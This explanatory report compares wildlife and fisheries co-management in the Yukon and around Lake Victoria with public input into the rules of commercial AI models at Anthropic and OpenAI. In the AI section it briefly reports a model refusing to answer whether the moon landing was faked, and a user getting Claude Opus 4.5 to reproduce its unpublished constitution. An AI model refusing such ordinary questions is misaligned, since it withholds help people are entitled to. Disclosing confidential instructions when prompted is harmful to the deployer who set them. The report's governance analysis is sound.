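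A footnote to the 2005 paper contains the best evidence that taking part can backfire. After the committee's work, the Kluane First Nation tried to get protection for the sheep written into its land claim agreement, which would have given it something closer to a binding right. Government negotiators refused on the grounds that the committee, an advisory body the First Nation had helped to create, already dealt with the matter.

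Nadasdy also argues that the committee, if anything, increased the biologists' power. This is harder to show, because the biologists controlled sheep management before the committee existed, and the negotiators might have found another reason to refuse. His point about the demands on people's time is better supported, since Burwash Landing had about 40 year-round adult residents to fill seats on a growing number of boards.

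By 2002 ministers had rejected only four of the territory-wide board's recommendations, and the two sides had compromised on three of those. In 2003 the board made 34 recommendations on captive wildlife, including game farming, which many First Nation people consider disrespectful to animals. The minister accepted seven, changed or replaced nine and rejected 18. There may have been few rejections before 2003 because the board had real influence, or because its members avoided proposals they expected a minister to refuse, as the Kluane hunter did.

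Nadasdy suggested giving First Nations full authority over local wildlife, though he admitted that most people involved in co-management would find this impractical. It would have settled who made decisions about the Ruby Range, but the First Nation would still have had to find out whether hunting or weather was killing the sheep. Nadasdy did not claim that one committee's history applies everywhere, but he was suspicious of the literature because he could not find any northern case in it that its author called a failure.

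### What a committee can check

Peter Usher, a consultant who had chaired a wildlife co-management body, was more hopeful about working within existing procedures. In *Traditional Ecological Knowledge in Environmental Assessment and Management* (2000), he divided traditional ecological knowledge into four categories and argued that a public body should treat each differently. The table applies his categories to the sheep dispute.

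| Category | Example | What a committee can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the environment, and conclusions drawn from them | A hunter saw 600 sheep from one mountain | Compare the observation with other evidence, and test the conclusions |
| Past and present use of the land | Families had hunting camps in the Ruby Range | Check it against interviews, maps and archaeology |
| Values | People should speak of sheep with respect | Confirm that the community holds this value, but not test it as true or false |
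| Worldview | Sheep are intelligent social beings | Use it to understand the other three |

The argument about old rams falls into two categories. It rests on a view of sheep as social beings, which a committee cannot test, but it also predicts that young rams will do worse where hunters have removed the old ones. A committee can check that prediction without first agreeing on the view behind it. Usher recommends recording observations separately from the conclusions people draw from them, since officials who reject a conclusion may otherwise dismiss the observations as anecdotes.

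Usher had seen this succeed when he served on a panel reviewing a proposed nickel mine at Voisey's Bay in Labrador. The Labrador Inuit Association chose experienced Inuit to give evidence at the technical hearings, where they described the local sea ice and coastal waters and predicted the effects of the mine's ships and aircraft. They answered questions just as other experts did. According to Usher, who was judging his own panel's work, their evidence went well beyond both the company's study and the other experts' testimony.

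In *Traditional Ecological Knowledge and Inuit* (1999), Wenzel likewise held that traditional knowledge should be subject to the same rules as other information, though its holders deserve closer ethical care because the knowledge is often tied to individuals. Usher notes that many Indigenous people resist writing it down at all, because others can then take it away and use it out of context. The Kluane elders had some reason to worry about this. Nadasdy observes that once the biologists had a written version of what the elders knew, they no longer needed to invite the elders.

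Usher expected the objection that he was fitting traditional knowledge to existing procedures instead of changing them. He answered that Indigenous people had helped negotiate those procedures, and that everyone would gain if the knowledge were first shown to be useful there. The sheep committee's experience shows a weakness in this answer. Testing takes years and money, and somebody has to decide what happens in the meantime. In the Yukon, the outfitters could keep hunting because proof was lacking. In the polar bear dispute, where the court required no particular method of integrating the two kinds of knowledge, officials treated uncertainty as a reason to cut Inuit hunting. The burden of proof fell on the Indigenous side both times, although the Kluane members were asking for less hunting and the Inuit for more.

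### Learning over longer periods

The sheep committee had less than three years. Fikret Berkes, Derek Armitage and other co-management researchers emphasize what partners learn from each other over a much longer time. In their view, hunters and scientists who plan research and interpret the results together can produce knowledge that neither group had at the start. They call this co-production, which differs from trying to merge two finished bodies of knowledge.

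Manseau, Parlee and Ayles, who cite Berkes, write that traditional knowledge can change even the basic assumptions of wildlife management. They also say a change in who holds power is often critical, so they are closer to Nadasdy than the debate sometimes suggests.

The Alaska Beluga Whale Committee illustrates the more hopeful view. *Integration or co-optation*, a study of how the committee used hunters' and scientists' knowledge, reports that hunters helped propose hypotheses, collect samples and interpret data. Many hunters still saw science as a tool of state control. The study attributed the committee's success partly to frequent contact between hunters and scientists, and partly to a membership structure that gave hunters real power. The sheep committee also had plenty of contact, but very little shared power.

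First Nations in the southwest Yukon have also influenced what researchers study. The government released 170 wood bison there between 1988 and 1992. The herd did well, but local people worried about its effects on other wildlife and on themselves. They asked for a study of those effects, and the government agreed (Clark et al., 2016, *Impacts of reintroduced bison on First Nations people in Yukon, Canada*).

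### The sheep since 2023

The Yukon government now takes stronger action on sheep than it did in the 1990s, though it still relies heavily on aerial surveys. The Government of Yukon's *Government consults on conservation measures for sheep populations in southwest Yukon* reports that surveys in 2022 and 2023 found 16 percent fewer sheep in the Ruby Range than in 2015, and 63 percent fewer in the Donjek area. The Kluane First Nation asked for hunting closures in 2023, but the two sides could not agree.

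The following year the government closed the Donjek area to all licensed hunters, including the outfitters' clients. "Finally, we're seeing a partnership," Chief Bob Dickson said in APTN News' *Kluane First Nation supports Yukon's decision to close Dall sheep hunt*. The government, the First Nations and several boards also signed a memorandum promising a long-term plan for the region's sheep. A new survey later showed some improvement but still too few sheep, and in November 2026 the government extended the closure to 31 October 2027, according to Government of Yukon's *Sheep hunting closure in Game Management Subzone 5–17 extended to support population* (2026).

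The compulsory closure went far beyond what the sheep committee achieved, but it came after the government's own surveys had found a severe decline, and it did not cover the Ruby Range. Official guidelines still define the sustainable kill as full-curl rams equal to up to 4 percent of a stable population, not counting lambs, so the elders' objection to the rule has had no visible effect.

The later declines have not settled the argument about causes either. According to the Kluane National Park Management Board's *Help protect Dall's sheep in Kluane National Park and Reserve*, sheep numbers in the park have recently been the lowest on record, partly because lamb counts were extremely low from 2019 to 2022. Outfitters do not hunt in the park, so something else must be harming the sheep there. A closure could still help a small herd recover from losses that hunters did not cause.

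The government has sometimes acted on elders' values when managing other animals. For the 2025–26 season, it banned grizzly hunting within 100 metres of part of the Haines Road in response to concerns from Champagne and Aishihik elders about hunting near Klukshu, a traditional village (Government of Yukon). A roadside ban costs outfitters much less than a sheep quota would, so it is fairly weak evidence that the agency has changed.

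In October 2026 the territory and the Ross River Dena Council, a First Nation government, agreed to set up the Yukon's first joint wildlife body outside a treaty (Government of Yukon, 2026). Like the sheep committee, the new body can only make recommendations, but it will make them to the First Nation's government as well as the territory's.

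## Lake Victoria and the comparative studies: co-management set up from above

In the North American cases, the tribes, whalers, Inuit and First Nations had their own governments or organisations that could press for a share of authority. Around Lake Victoria, governments and foreign donors designed the fishers' organisations and set them up at landing sites in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Fishers got elections, offices and patrol duties but very little say over the fishing rules. Uganda suspended its organisations in 2015, and its army took over enforcement in 2017.

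### How the beach management units began

Lake Victoria has about 1,500 landing sites and 200,000 fishers. Its most valuable fish is the Nile perch, which colonial authorities introduced in the 1950s. By the 1990s, factories were buying most of the large perch for export. The catch fell from 340,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 250,000 a year in the 2000s. The lake's managers blamed the growing number of boats and the spread of illegal gear, such as fine-meshed nets that catch young fish.

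The three fisheries departments turned to co-management in the late 1990s. *The political economy of fisheries co-management* (Nunan, 2020) gives several reasons. Economic reforms had left the departments short of staff and money, other countries were adopting the approach, and officials expected fishers to obey rules they had helped to manage. The World Bank funded the first co-management organisations, called beach management units. From 2004 the European Union paid for a common design around the whole lake, and a working group of fisheries officials wrote the guidelines.

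Everyone who worked in fishing at a landing site had to register with its unit, including boat crews, boat owners, fish traders and net menders. The members formed an assembly, which was supposed to meet every three months, and elected a committee of 9 to 15 people. Male boat owners had dominated earlier landing site committees, so the guidelines divided up the seats:

- 30 percent for boat owners;
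- 30 percent for boat crew;
- 30 percent for processors, boat builders and other trades;
- 10 percent for fish traders.

At least three members had to be women.

Uganda put its version into law in *The Fish (Beach Management) Rules, 2003*. People had to belong to a beach management unit to get a licence to catch or sell fish. Each unit's chairperson had the powers of a fisheries officer. Its committee made bylaws, patrolled with officials, kept catch records, settled disputes between members and helped decide which boat owners got licences. It could also set up no-fishing zones in consultation with the government. Members voted by lining up behind their candidate, so a boat owner standing for office could see which of his crew voted for someone else.

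The units were to get their money from a quarter of the fees for permits to transport fish, a charge on each boat's landings, and any profit if a unit won the contract to run its landing site. Committee members were unpaid unless the assembly found money for them. The donor project ended in 2008, and the governments did little to replace it. Networks that linked the units around the lake soon became fairly inactive.

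Although the units had a long list of duties, the governments kept control of the main fishing rules, such as mesh sizes and banned gear. The units had more freedom over matters on the beach, such as how to handle fish and how much to fine a member for fighting. *From Co-Operation to Coercion in Fisheries Management* (Mpomwenda, Tómasson and colleagues, 2023) describes co-management imposed from above like this as "instructive", the lowest step on Sen and Nielsen's scale.

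### Four Kenyan beaches

In *Promoting Social Accountability for Equitable Fisheries Within Beach Management Units* (2019), Etiegni, Kooy and Irvine studied four of the 321 beach management units on the Kenyan shore. Local fisheries offices had ranked two of the four as high performers and two as low performers. The researchers interviewed 52 people in 2013 and 2014, held a group discussion at each beach without leaders or officials present, and read the units' records.

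| What the rules required | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Each unit writes a co-management plan for its waters | None of the four had written one |
| The assembly meets four times a year | Two units had held at least one meeting in a year, and two had held none |
| Courts deal with people who break fishing rules | 75 percent of fisherfolk said unit leaders mostly dealt with them instead |
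| Leaders bank the fines they collect | Some leaders admitted sharing the money |

All four chairpersons were boat owners. A fisherman explained that in election years, a boat owner who wanted the post would pay other people's registration fees so that they could vote for him. A trader said that candidates also promised to supply voters with fish. Members of the largest clans held most of the leading positions, much as they had when clan elders and chiefs ran the beaches.

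The reserved seats did little to change this. Most fishers worked for boat owners, and few would stand against an employer who might also have paid their fee. Women had at least three seats on each committee, but Etiegni and colleagues cite earlier research in Tanzania and Uganda that found unequal relations between men and women had limited the units' benefits. A seat is also of little use if the chairperson, who alone can call an assembly, doesn't call one.

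Fishers said leaders enforced the rules mainly against people they had no ties to. One said a chairperson who caught a relative with illegal gear would let him keep it, but would confiscate a stranger's. Another said his chairperson owned four beach seines, which are banned nets that crews haul in from the shore. Leaders also warned friends and family before government patrols.

Much of this is accusation, and members who had lost gear or an election had reason to complain, but the researchers saw some of it themselves. At one beach, most of the seines disappeared shortly before an inspection and came back afterwards. At another, the treasurer told them anyone could see the accounts, then declined to produce them. Over 90 percent of the fisherfolk said leaders kept them out of decisions about money. One boat owner said leaders might accuse anyone who asked about the money of illegal fishing.

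The leaders also resented working without pay, which one called "basically charity work". Giving unpaid people the power to collect fines made it likely that some would keep the money. Members still preferred to take their quarrels to the unit rather than to the chief, because they expected milder penalties.

Few people on these beaches thought they shared authority over the fishery. When Etiegni and colleagues asked where the fishing rules came from, 96 percent said the government. A fisheries officer asked how officials could let the units write rules "unless we are ready to lose our jobs". One unit leader saw no need for a local plan, because the law already specified which nets were legal and where fish bred.

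### Bribery around the lake

Nunan, Cepić and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance, corruption and co-management*, found similar problems in all three countries. In 2015 they interviewed 133 people at 18 landing sites, six in each country. They asked about illegal fishing but not about corruption, yet half of the 34 boat owners and 17 of the 36 crew members brought up bribery themselves. The others weren't asked about it, so these figures may understate how many people knew of bribes. Committee members also helped find interviewees, which probably discouraged criticism of the committees.

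People accused fisheries officers, police, court officials and unit leaders of taking bribes. Some officers allegedly sold the nets they seized to fishers at other beaches. A boat crew member in Uganda said the police resold nets at the landing site and then came back to confiscate them again. Fishers also said fisheries officers influenced committee elections to install people who would collect bribes for them. In meetings, politicians asked for enforcement, but they then protected illegal fishers who might vote for them.

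The poorest people were the most likely to end up in court. One Ugandan boat owner refused to pay a bribe of 1.2 million shillings after officers caught his crew with a beach seine. The officers prosecuted the crew, and the owner paid a fine of 500,000 shillings and then switched to legal fishing. A Tanzanian trader gave up processing undersized fish after a similar experience. Consistent prosecution might therefore have worked, but few cases reached a court.

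Nunan and colleagues describe corruption as a collective action problem, in which anyone who behaves well alone does worse. A fisher who buys a legal net pays more and catches fewer small fish, but the young fish still die if the neighbours keep using fine mesh and bribing the patrols. A committee faces the same problem when it confiscates illegal nets and the police sell them back.

Nearly nine in ten of the boat owners, crew and traders agreed that the government should regulate fishing, and many fishers wanted it to enforce its own law. Lake Victoria differs in this from the salmon and bowhead disputes, where people with a strong claim of their own rejected the government's limits.

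It is less clear whether co-management caused the corruption. Committees that help license boats and seize gear increase the number of people worth bribing. But researchers had reported bribes on the lake before the units existed, and many bribe-takers did not belong to one. Ugandan fishers complained most bitterly about special enforcement officers, whom the fisheries minister had appointed outside the normal department. These officers allegedly had no boats, engines or fuel of their own and covered their costs by demanding bribes, even from people who had broken no rule.

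### Uganda turns to the army

In November 2015 President Yoweri Museveni suspended Uganda's units, which had numbered 409 on the lake the year before. National Geographic reported that the stated purpose was to end corruption. The suspension came as the 2016 election season was starting. Because the units existed under rules made by a minister, the president could remove them far more easily than Washington's governor could have removed the tribes from salmon management.

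Some powerful people in the industry had wanted the units gone. Mpomwenda and colleagues identify the Association of Fishers and Lake Users, dominated by commercial perch fishers with motorboats, as one of the main groups behind the suspension. When the army's Fisheries Protection Unit began operations in February 2017, commercial fishers lent it boats and engines, and the association appointed two people at every major landing site to report illegal fishing.

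The soldiers enforced much the same rules as before, including a ban on boats shorter than 28 feet. The ban mainly affected people who paddled small boats near the shore. The table combines counts of the Ugandan fleet before and after the first years of army enforcement with the army's own records of what it seized.

| | 2016 | 2020 | Seized, February 2017 to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddled boats | about 17,000 | 8,500 | 27,880 boats of all kinds |
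| Monofilament nets (illegal) | almost 32,000 | about 15,000 | about 540,000 |
| Undersized longline hooks (illegal) | about 4 million | about 1 million | – |
| Legal longline hooks | about 500,000 | 3.3 million | – |

Illegal fishing gear became much less common, but people replaced a great deal of what they lost. About 80 percent of the seized boats, or 22,300, were small paddled ones. The paddled fleet shrank by only 8,500, so owners must have built or bought roughly this many new boats during the campaign:

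22,300 − 8,500 = 13,800 boats

The soldiers seized more small boats than had existed at the start. Mpomwenda and colleagues note that the government had offered the owners no other way to make a living. An army commander told the researchers that someone with a small boat and three cheap monofilament nets could earn back the cost within a few days.

### Fish and people under army enforcement

The campaign was supposed to restore catches and exports. By 2019, perch exports were 60 percent higher than at the end of the co-management period, and six new processing factories had opened. But exports fell in 2020 and reached their lowest point in 2021. The pandemic may explain part of this fall.

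The catch is harder to judge. Paddled boats landed about 13,000 tonnes of perch in 2015, 35 percent of the total, and about 8,000 tonnes in 2021, or 13 percent. These figures imply that the total catch grew from about 37,000 tonnes to 62,000. Mpomwenda and colleagues did not find the increase statistically significant, and they lacked survey data for 8 of the 17 years they studied. The 2021 catch was also still well below the roughly 90,000 tonnes landed in 2005.

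A better sign of the state of the stock is how much fish a crew catches for a given effort. Motorboats with gillnets caught 4.5 kilograms of perch per net panel per hour in 2005, 3 kilograms in 2015 and 1.8 in 2021. Catch rates fell by a third in the last ten years of co-management and by a further 40 percent in the next six. Mpomwenda and colleagues think there were too many motorboats. The army had removed thousands of small boats, but the larger ones multiplied, and many crews went after the biggest perch, whose swim bladders are exported at very high prices.

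This is reasonable evidence that the army did not rebuild the stock, but weak evidence that the units would have done better, because nobody knows what catches would have been if the units had stayed. Pollution and algae also affect where large fish can live. A comparison with Kenyan and Tanzanian waters over the same years would help separate the army's effect from changes in the whole lake.

The research provides less information about how soldiers treated people. Mpomwenda and colleagues report that the operations followed the regulations, but they base their account of the operations on interviews with eight senior commanders. They suggest interviewing fishers and local officials next, and they warn that removing so many small boats could break up fishing communities.

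New landing site committees replaced the elected ones and worked alongside the soldiers, but opportunities for corruption remained, and fishers soon made familiar complaints about them. According to Daily Monitor's *Mukono disbands fishing committees on landing sites*, Mukono district disbanded its committees for failing to stop illegal fishing, after reports that members had taken bribes, mistreated fishermen and burned down their houses.

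### Uganda in 2026

In December 2025 Museveni dissolved all of Uganda's landing site committees after persistent complaints from fishing communities. allAfrica's *Museveni Dissolves Fisheries Protection Unit* (2025) reports that new committees were to include local fishing communities and investors, and that two generals would supervise their formation. Despite the headline, the army stayed on the lake, and its fisheries unit became the 155 Marines Battalion.

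The army also continued to decide who could fish. In June 2026, officers told people in Mpigi district that each landing site could have at most 200 fishermen and 66 boats. A district security committee was to form the new oversight committees (Ssekidde 2026, *Mpigi*). Some residents welcomed the limits, and others asked for time to organise the landing sites themselves.

In July the fisheries minister, Robert Migadde Ndugwa, barred the soldiers from taking seized fish and nets to their barracks, according to *Security officers banned from taking illegal fishing exhibits to barracks* (Nsubuga, 2026). They must now give undersized fish to people at the landing site and destroy illegal gear in public. This is a sensible response to the resale of nets, because anyone on the beach can see whether the soldiers obey.

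In October Migadde told a parliamentary committee that landing site committees would take over some of the soldiers' work. But he ruled out new elections, saying fishermen had been "electing their friends who are ring leaders in conducting illegal fishing". allAfrica's *Government Moves to Return Fisheries Management to Fishermen* (2026) reports that the government would instead use existing elected landing site councils. The regulations still had to go to Cabinet. They would also reduce the permitted length of boats that fish for mukene, a small silver fish, from 29 feet to 24. Soldiers had for years seized boats for being shorter than 28 feet.

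For now, the marines still police the lake. On 1 December 2026, the Nile Post reported that the marines had arrested two serving police officers and two other people over robberies of fishermen and boat operators (allAfrica's *UPDF Marine Arrests Two Police Officers, Two Others Over Lake Victoria Robberies* (2026)).

### Comparing many fisheries

One lake cannot show how co-management usually turns out, especially a lake in three countries where corruption is widespread. Researchers have therefore compared many fisheries and looked for features that the successful ones have in common. Nunan lists several from this literature:

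- capable leaders;
- a basis in law;
- outside help with design and start-up;
- clear membership;
- users who think the benefits are worth the effort.

Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo put the first of these at the head of their title in 2011, *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*. (Social capital is roughly the trust and ties among the people involved.)

Lake Victoria's units had a legal basis, outside help and clear membership, and on paper they also met several of Ostrom's design principles, but this was evidently not enough. Nunan blames the wider politics and economy, including interference by politicians, poorly funded local governments and a lack of jobs outside fishing. In their 2018 systematic review of small-scale fisheries co-management, D'Armengol and colleagues had to drop the economic and political setting from their analysis because almost none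 of the articles described it.

Comparisons can also make co-management look more successful than it is, because researchers may prefer to write about arrangements that worked, as Nadasdy suspected of the northern literature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 fisheries adopt co-management and 30 of them do well. Researchers write about 20 of the successes but only 14 of the 70 failures. The success rate among published cases is then:

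20 ÷ (20 + 14) = 59 percent

The true rate is 30 percent, and collecting more published cases would not correct the error if researchers kept choosing them in the same way.

The finding about leadership has a different weakness, since good leaders may be a result of good conditions. A fisheries officer on Lake Victoria described unit leaders who performed excellently until illegal fishers won them over with money. A single survey of many landing sites, taken afterwards, would find good leadership where there was little illegal fishing and bad leadership where there was a lot. Researchers could wrongly conclude that good leadership had reduced illegal fishing, when in this case illegal fishing had corrupted the leaders. To test the effect of leadership, they would need to follow fisheries over time, or compare places that got new leaders for reasons unrelated to the state of the fishery.

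Many studies also measure success by participants' satisfaction, alongside fishers' incomes and the state of the stock, so the result can depend on whom the researchers ask. In Kenya, unit leaders said they consulted the assembly before making decisions, while most members said the leaders ignored them.

Researchers have not shown unequivocally that co-management improves compliance, according to Nunan and colleagues, who cite work by Cinner and Huchery. Yet the central promise of co-management is that people obey rules they help to manage. In *The Fisheries Co-Management Guidebook*, Smallhorn-West, Abesamis and colleagues (2023) warn that bad co-management can be worse than no management. This warning goes against the interest of the guidebook's publishers, WorldFish and the Wildlife Conservation Society, which both promote co-management.

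### Who gains most

The best-supported finding is elite capture, in which people who already have money or status tend to gain the most. The evidence comes from close studies of particular places, so the finding depends less on how many successes get published, though researchers may also pick places where they expect to find capture. Besides the boat owners on Lake Victoria, Nunan cites research by Béné and colleagues that found traditional chiefs in control of co-management in several African countries. Etiegni and colleagues cite a similar study of a fishery in Albania. They also cite evidence that powerful local people sometimes use their position to benefit everyone, so capture is a common risk but not inevitable.

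Ending co-management in Uganda did not remove this advantage. Boat owners had led the beach units, and under the army the owners of motorboats did best. In both periods, people who paddled small boats or worked as crew had the least influence over enforcement and were the most exposed to it.

A tenants' panel for the housing agency's deployed model could develop the same problem. Tenants who sublet rooms might be better organised than their subtenants and freer to attend meetings. If they won most of the seats, they could support instructions for the model to say little about the rights of subtenants facing eviction, and the agency could report that tenants had approved them. Reserving seats for subtenants would help only if they could vote in secret and speak without risking their rooms. They would also need to be able to call a meeting without the chair's permission and see how the panel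 spent its money.

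## Public input into the rules of commercial AI models

Two AI companies have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible model answers, and compared their rankings with the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave.

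On Lake Victoria, governments gave fishers patrol duties but kept control of the fishing rules. Anthropic and OpenAI did ask the public about their models' rules, but they remained free to ignore the answers. Anthropic put one principle from the 2023 vote into a publicly available model, and OpenAI promised some changes to its Spec.

### How 1,000 Americans wrote principles for a chatbot

Anthropic's employees had written the constitution that the company used to train Claude. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, its 2023 report on the vote, Anthropic acknowledged its "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. Its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, described written principles as a way for the public to steer a model directly in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

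A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but could not balance the sample by race. To qualify, people had to pick generative AI or ChatGPT from lists of topics they had recently discussed and read about. In trials without this filter, many people were confused and sent in off-topic statements. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Collective Constitutional AI*, the academic paper on the project, that the filter would not bias the sample too much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42 percent had not, and the filter also excluded people who had heard of it but never talked about it. The filter would probably also have excluded a tenant who does not know that a model is answering her questions.

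Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but did not discuss the statements with one another.

The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, nonsensical or impossible to put into practice, which left 275. It dropped "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything.

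### Choosing principles by group

The researchers did not simply take the most popular statements. Polis sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of support:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement:

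0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57

The larger group had nearly twice as many members, so about 83 percent of all participants would support this statement. It would still be left out, because the lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. To reach that score, a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each.

The researchers set that threshold to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, because they worried that the training method might not work with a much longer or very different document.

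*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 critique, objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants chose would govern. The scoring rule partly addresses this, since the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. But it protects people who vote alike on many statements, and members of an affected community may not vote alike. Suppose 20 of the participants were tenants facing eviction, spread evenly across both groups, and all rejected a statement that 95 percent of the others supported. Agreement in each group would be about 93 percent, and the statement would score 0.87 and pass easily.

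The rule also excluded the hardest questions, such as whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. Participants disagreed about this, so neither position became a principle. The researchers also did not rank the principles that passed, so resolving conflicts between them was left to the model.

### What changed in the model

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes that kind of answer more likely.

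Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which was based on public input. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
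|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |
| Bias on nine social dimensions | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The ratings are Elo scores, as used in chess, and are based on people's comparisons of the models' answers. On the usual scale, a 22-point gap means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53 percent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues considered this gap barely statistically significant, and Anthropic had reported no significant difference the year before. Anthropic called the improvement in bias clear but small.

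Some differences were easier to see in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But the public's model declined more opinion-poll questions about politics, so its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group. The participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for an impartial model, not one that shared their opinions.

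None of these tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution. Anthropic had also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a particular principle. Washington's tribes could check their share of the salmon against a count, but the participants had no comparable way to check whether the model followed their principles.

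Both models were experiments. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution, an instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023. If about half of the public's 95 ideas were new to Anthropic, it adopted roughly one in fifty of the new ones. Anthropic credited the principle with reducing stereotype bias but gave no reasons in that paper for leaving out the rest.

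### OpenAI's survey of 2025

OODA Loop reported that OpenAI funded outside experiments in public input, then set up a Collective Alignment team to build such input into its products. A pilot with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in the February 2025 Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI described a fuller exercise that August in *Collective alignment* (2025).

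About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, and the others lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI showed each person 5 to 20 invented user requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each, but did not ask them to read the Model Spec. In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer.

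OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same four answers by how well they followed the Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random rankings would have agreed 50 percent of the time. OpenAI also warned that the ranker had already learned from human preference data. So it may have favoured answers people like even where the Spec did not clearly support them. An average can hide a group that disagreed much more often than the rest.

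The company turned disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed something the automated method missed, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read a million people's responses.

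### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It revised its guidance on political content, rejected a proposal on tailored political content because of the risk of mass targeting, and deferred one on erotica, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

OpenAI explained that participants had judged one conversation at a time. A persuasive political message may look harmless on its own but become dangerous when a model writes millions, each aimed at a different voter. Participants had similarly judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users would come to depend emotionally on a model. Reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, and what product changes were already under way.

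These objections are fair, but they apply partly to OpenAI's own survey. The company could have told participants about mass targeting and asked them again. It also did not check whether its final proposals matched what participants had meant, a limitation it acknowledged.

OpenAI was evidently able to reach many of the original participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reported a follow-up study in which 685 of them returned. OpenAI had them rank new answers but did not have them comment on the changes to the Spec. In the polar bear dispute, the wildlife board at least had one chance to answer the minister's stated objections before she made her final decision.

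OpenAI said the adopted changes would appear in the next version of the Spec. They may reach publicly used models later, because training can lag behind the Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the same document, OpenAI says many changes since the first version came from public feedback, including efforts to gather democratic input, but it does not trace any change from this survey to a particular model.

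A deployer can also undo some of what the public achieves. Many of the Spec's rules are defaults, which deployers and users may change. Even if participants had persuaded OpenAI that a model should, by default, mention possible legal problems with a document, the housing agency could still tell the model never to comment on eviction notices.

### What the companies have done since

OpenAI has used the survey mainly for research. The follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues drew on about 15,000 criteria from the original survey, some supplied by OpenAI and some written by participants. The researchers scored answers by how well they met the criteria, then tested the scores with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time, so the criteria are somewhat useful for predicting what the people surveyed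 would like.

OpenAI published the criteria in a full version, which includes conflicting views, and a shorter one. On universal basic income, for instance, the full version contains both a request for balanced arguments and one for a clear, one-sided stance. The shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per question, and for this question it keeps only the balanced approach. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and state that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

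Any OpenAI employee can propose changes to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company lists public feedback as one of several inputs. In March 2026 it released tests of whether its models follow the Spec, which give outsiders a way to check.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the company's reasoning. It runs to 79 pages, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and expected to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields on later versions. It did not mention a new public vote in its announcement. The one principle that came from the public had been added to the old list, and nothing obliged Anthropic to carry it over to the constitution.

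Anthropic was already using a version of its new constitution for Claude in training before it told the public. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the text in late 2025, and that an Anthropic employee then confirmed it was real.

Anthropic has since talked to more outsiders. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes they "might inform" the constitution's content and the values it trains into Claude. It has held more than a dozen such gatherings, according to Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us*.

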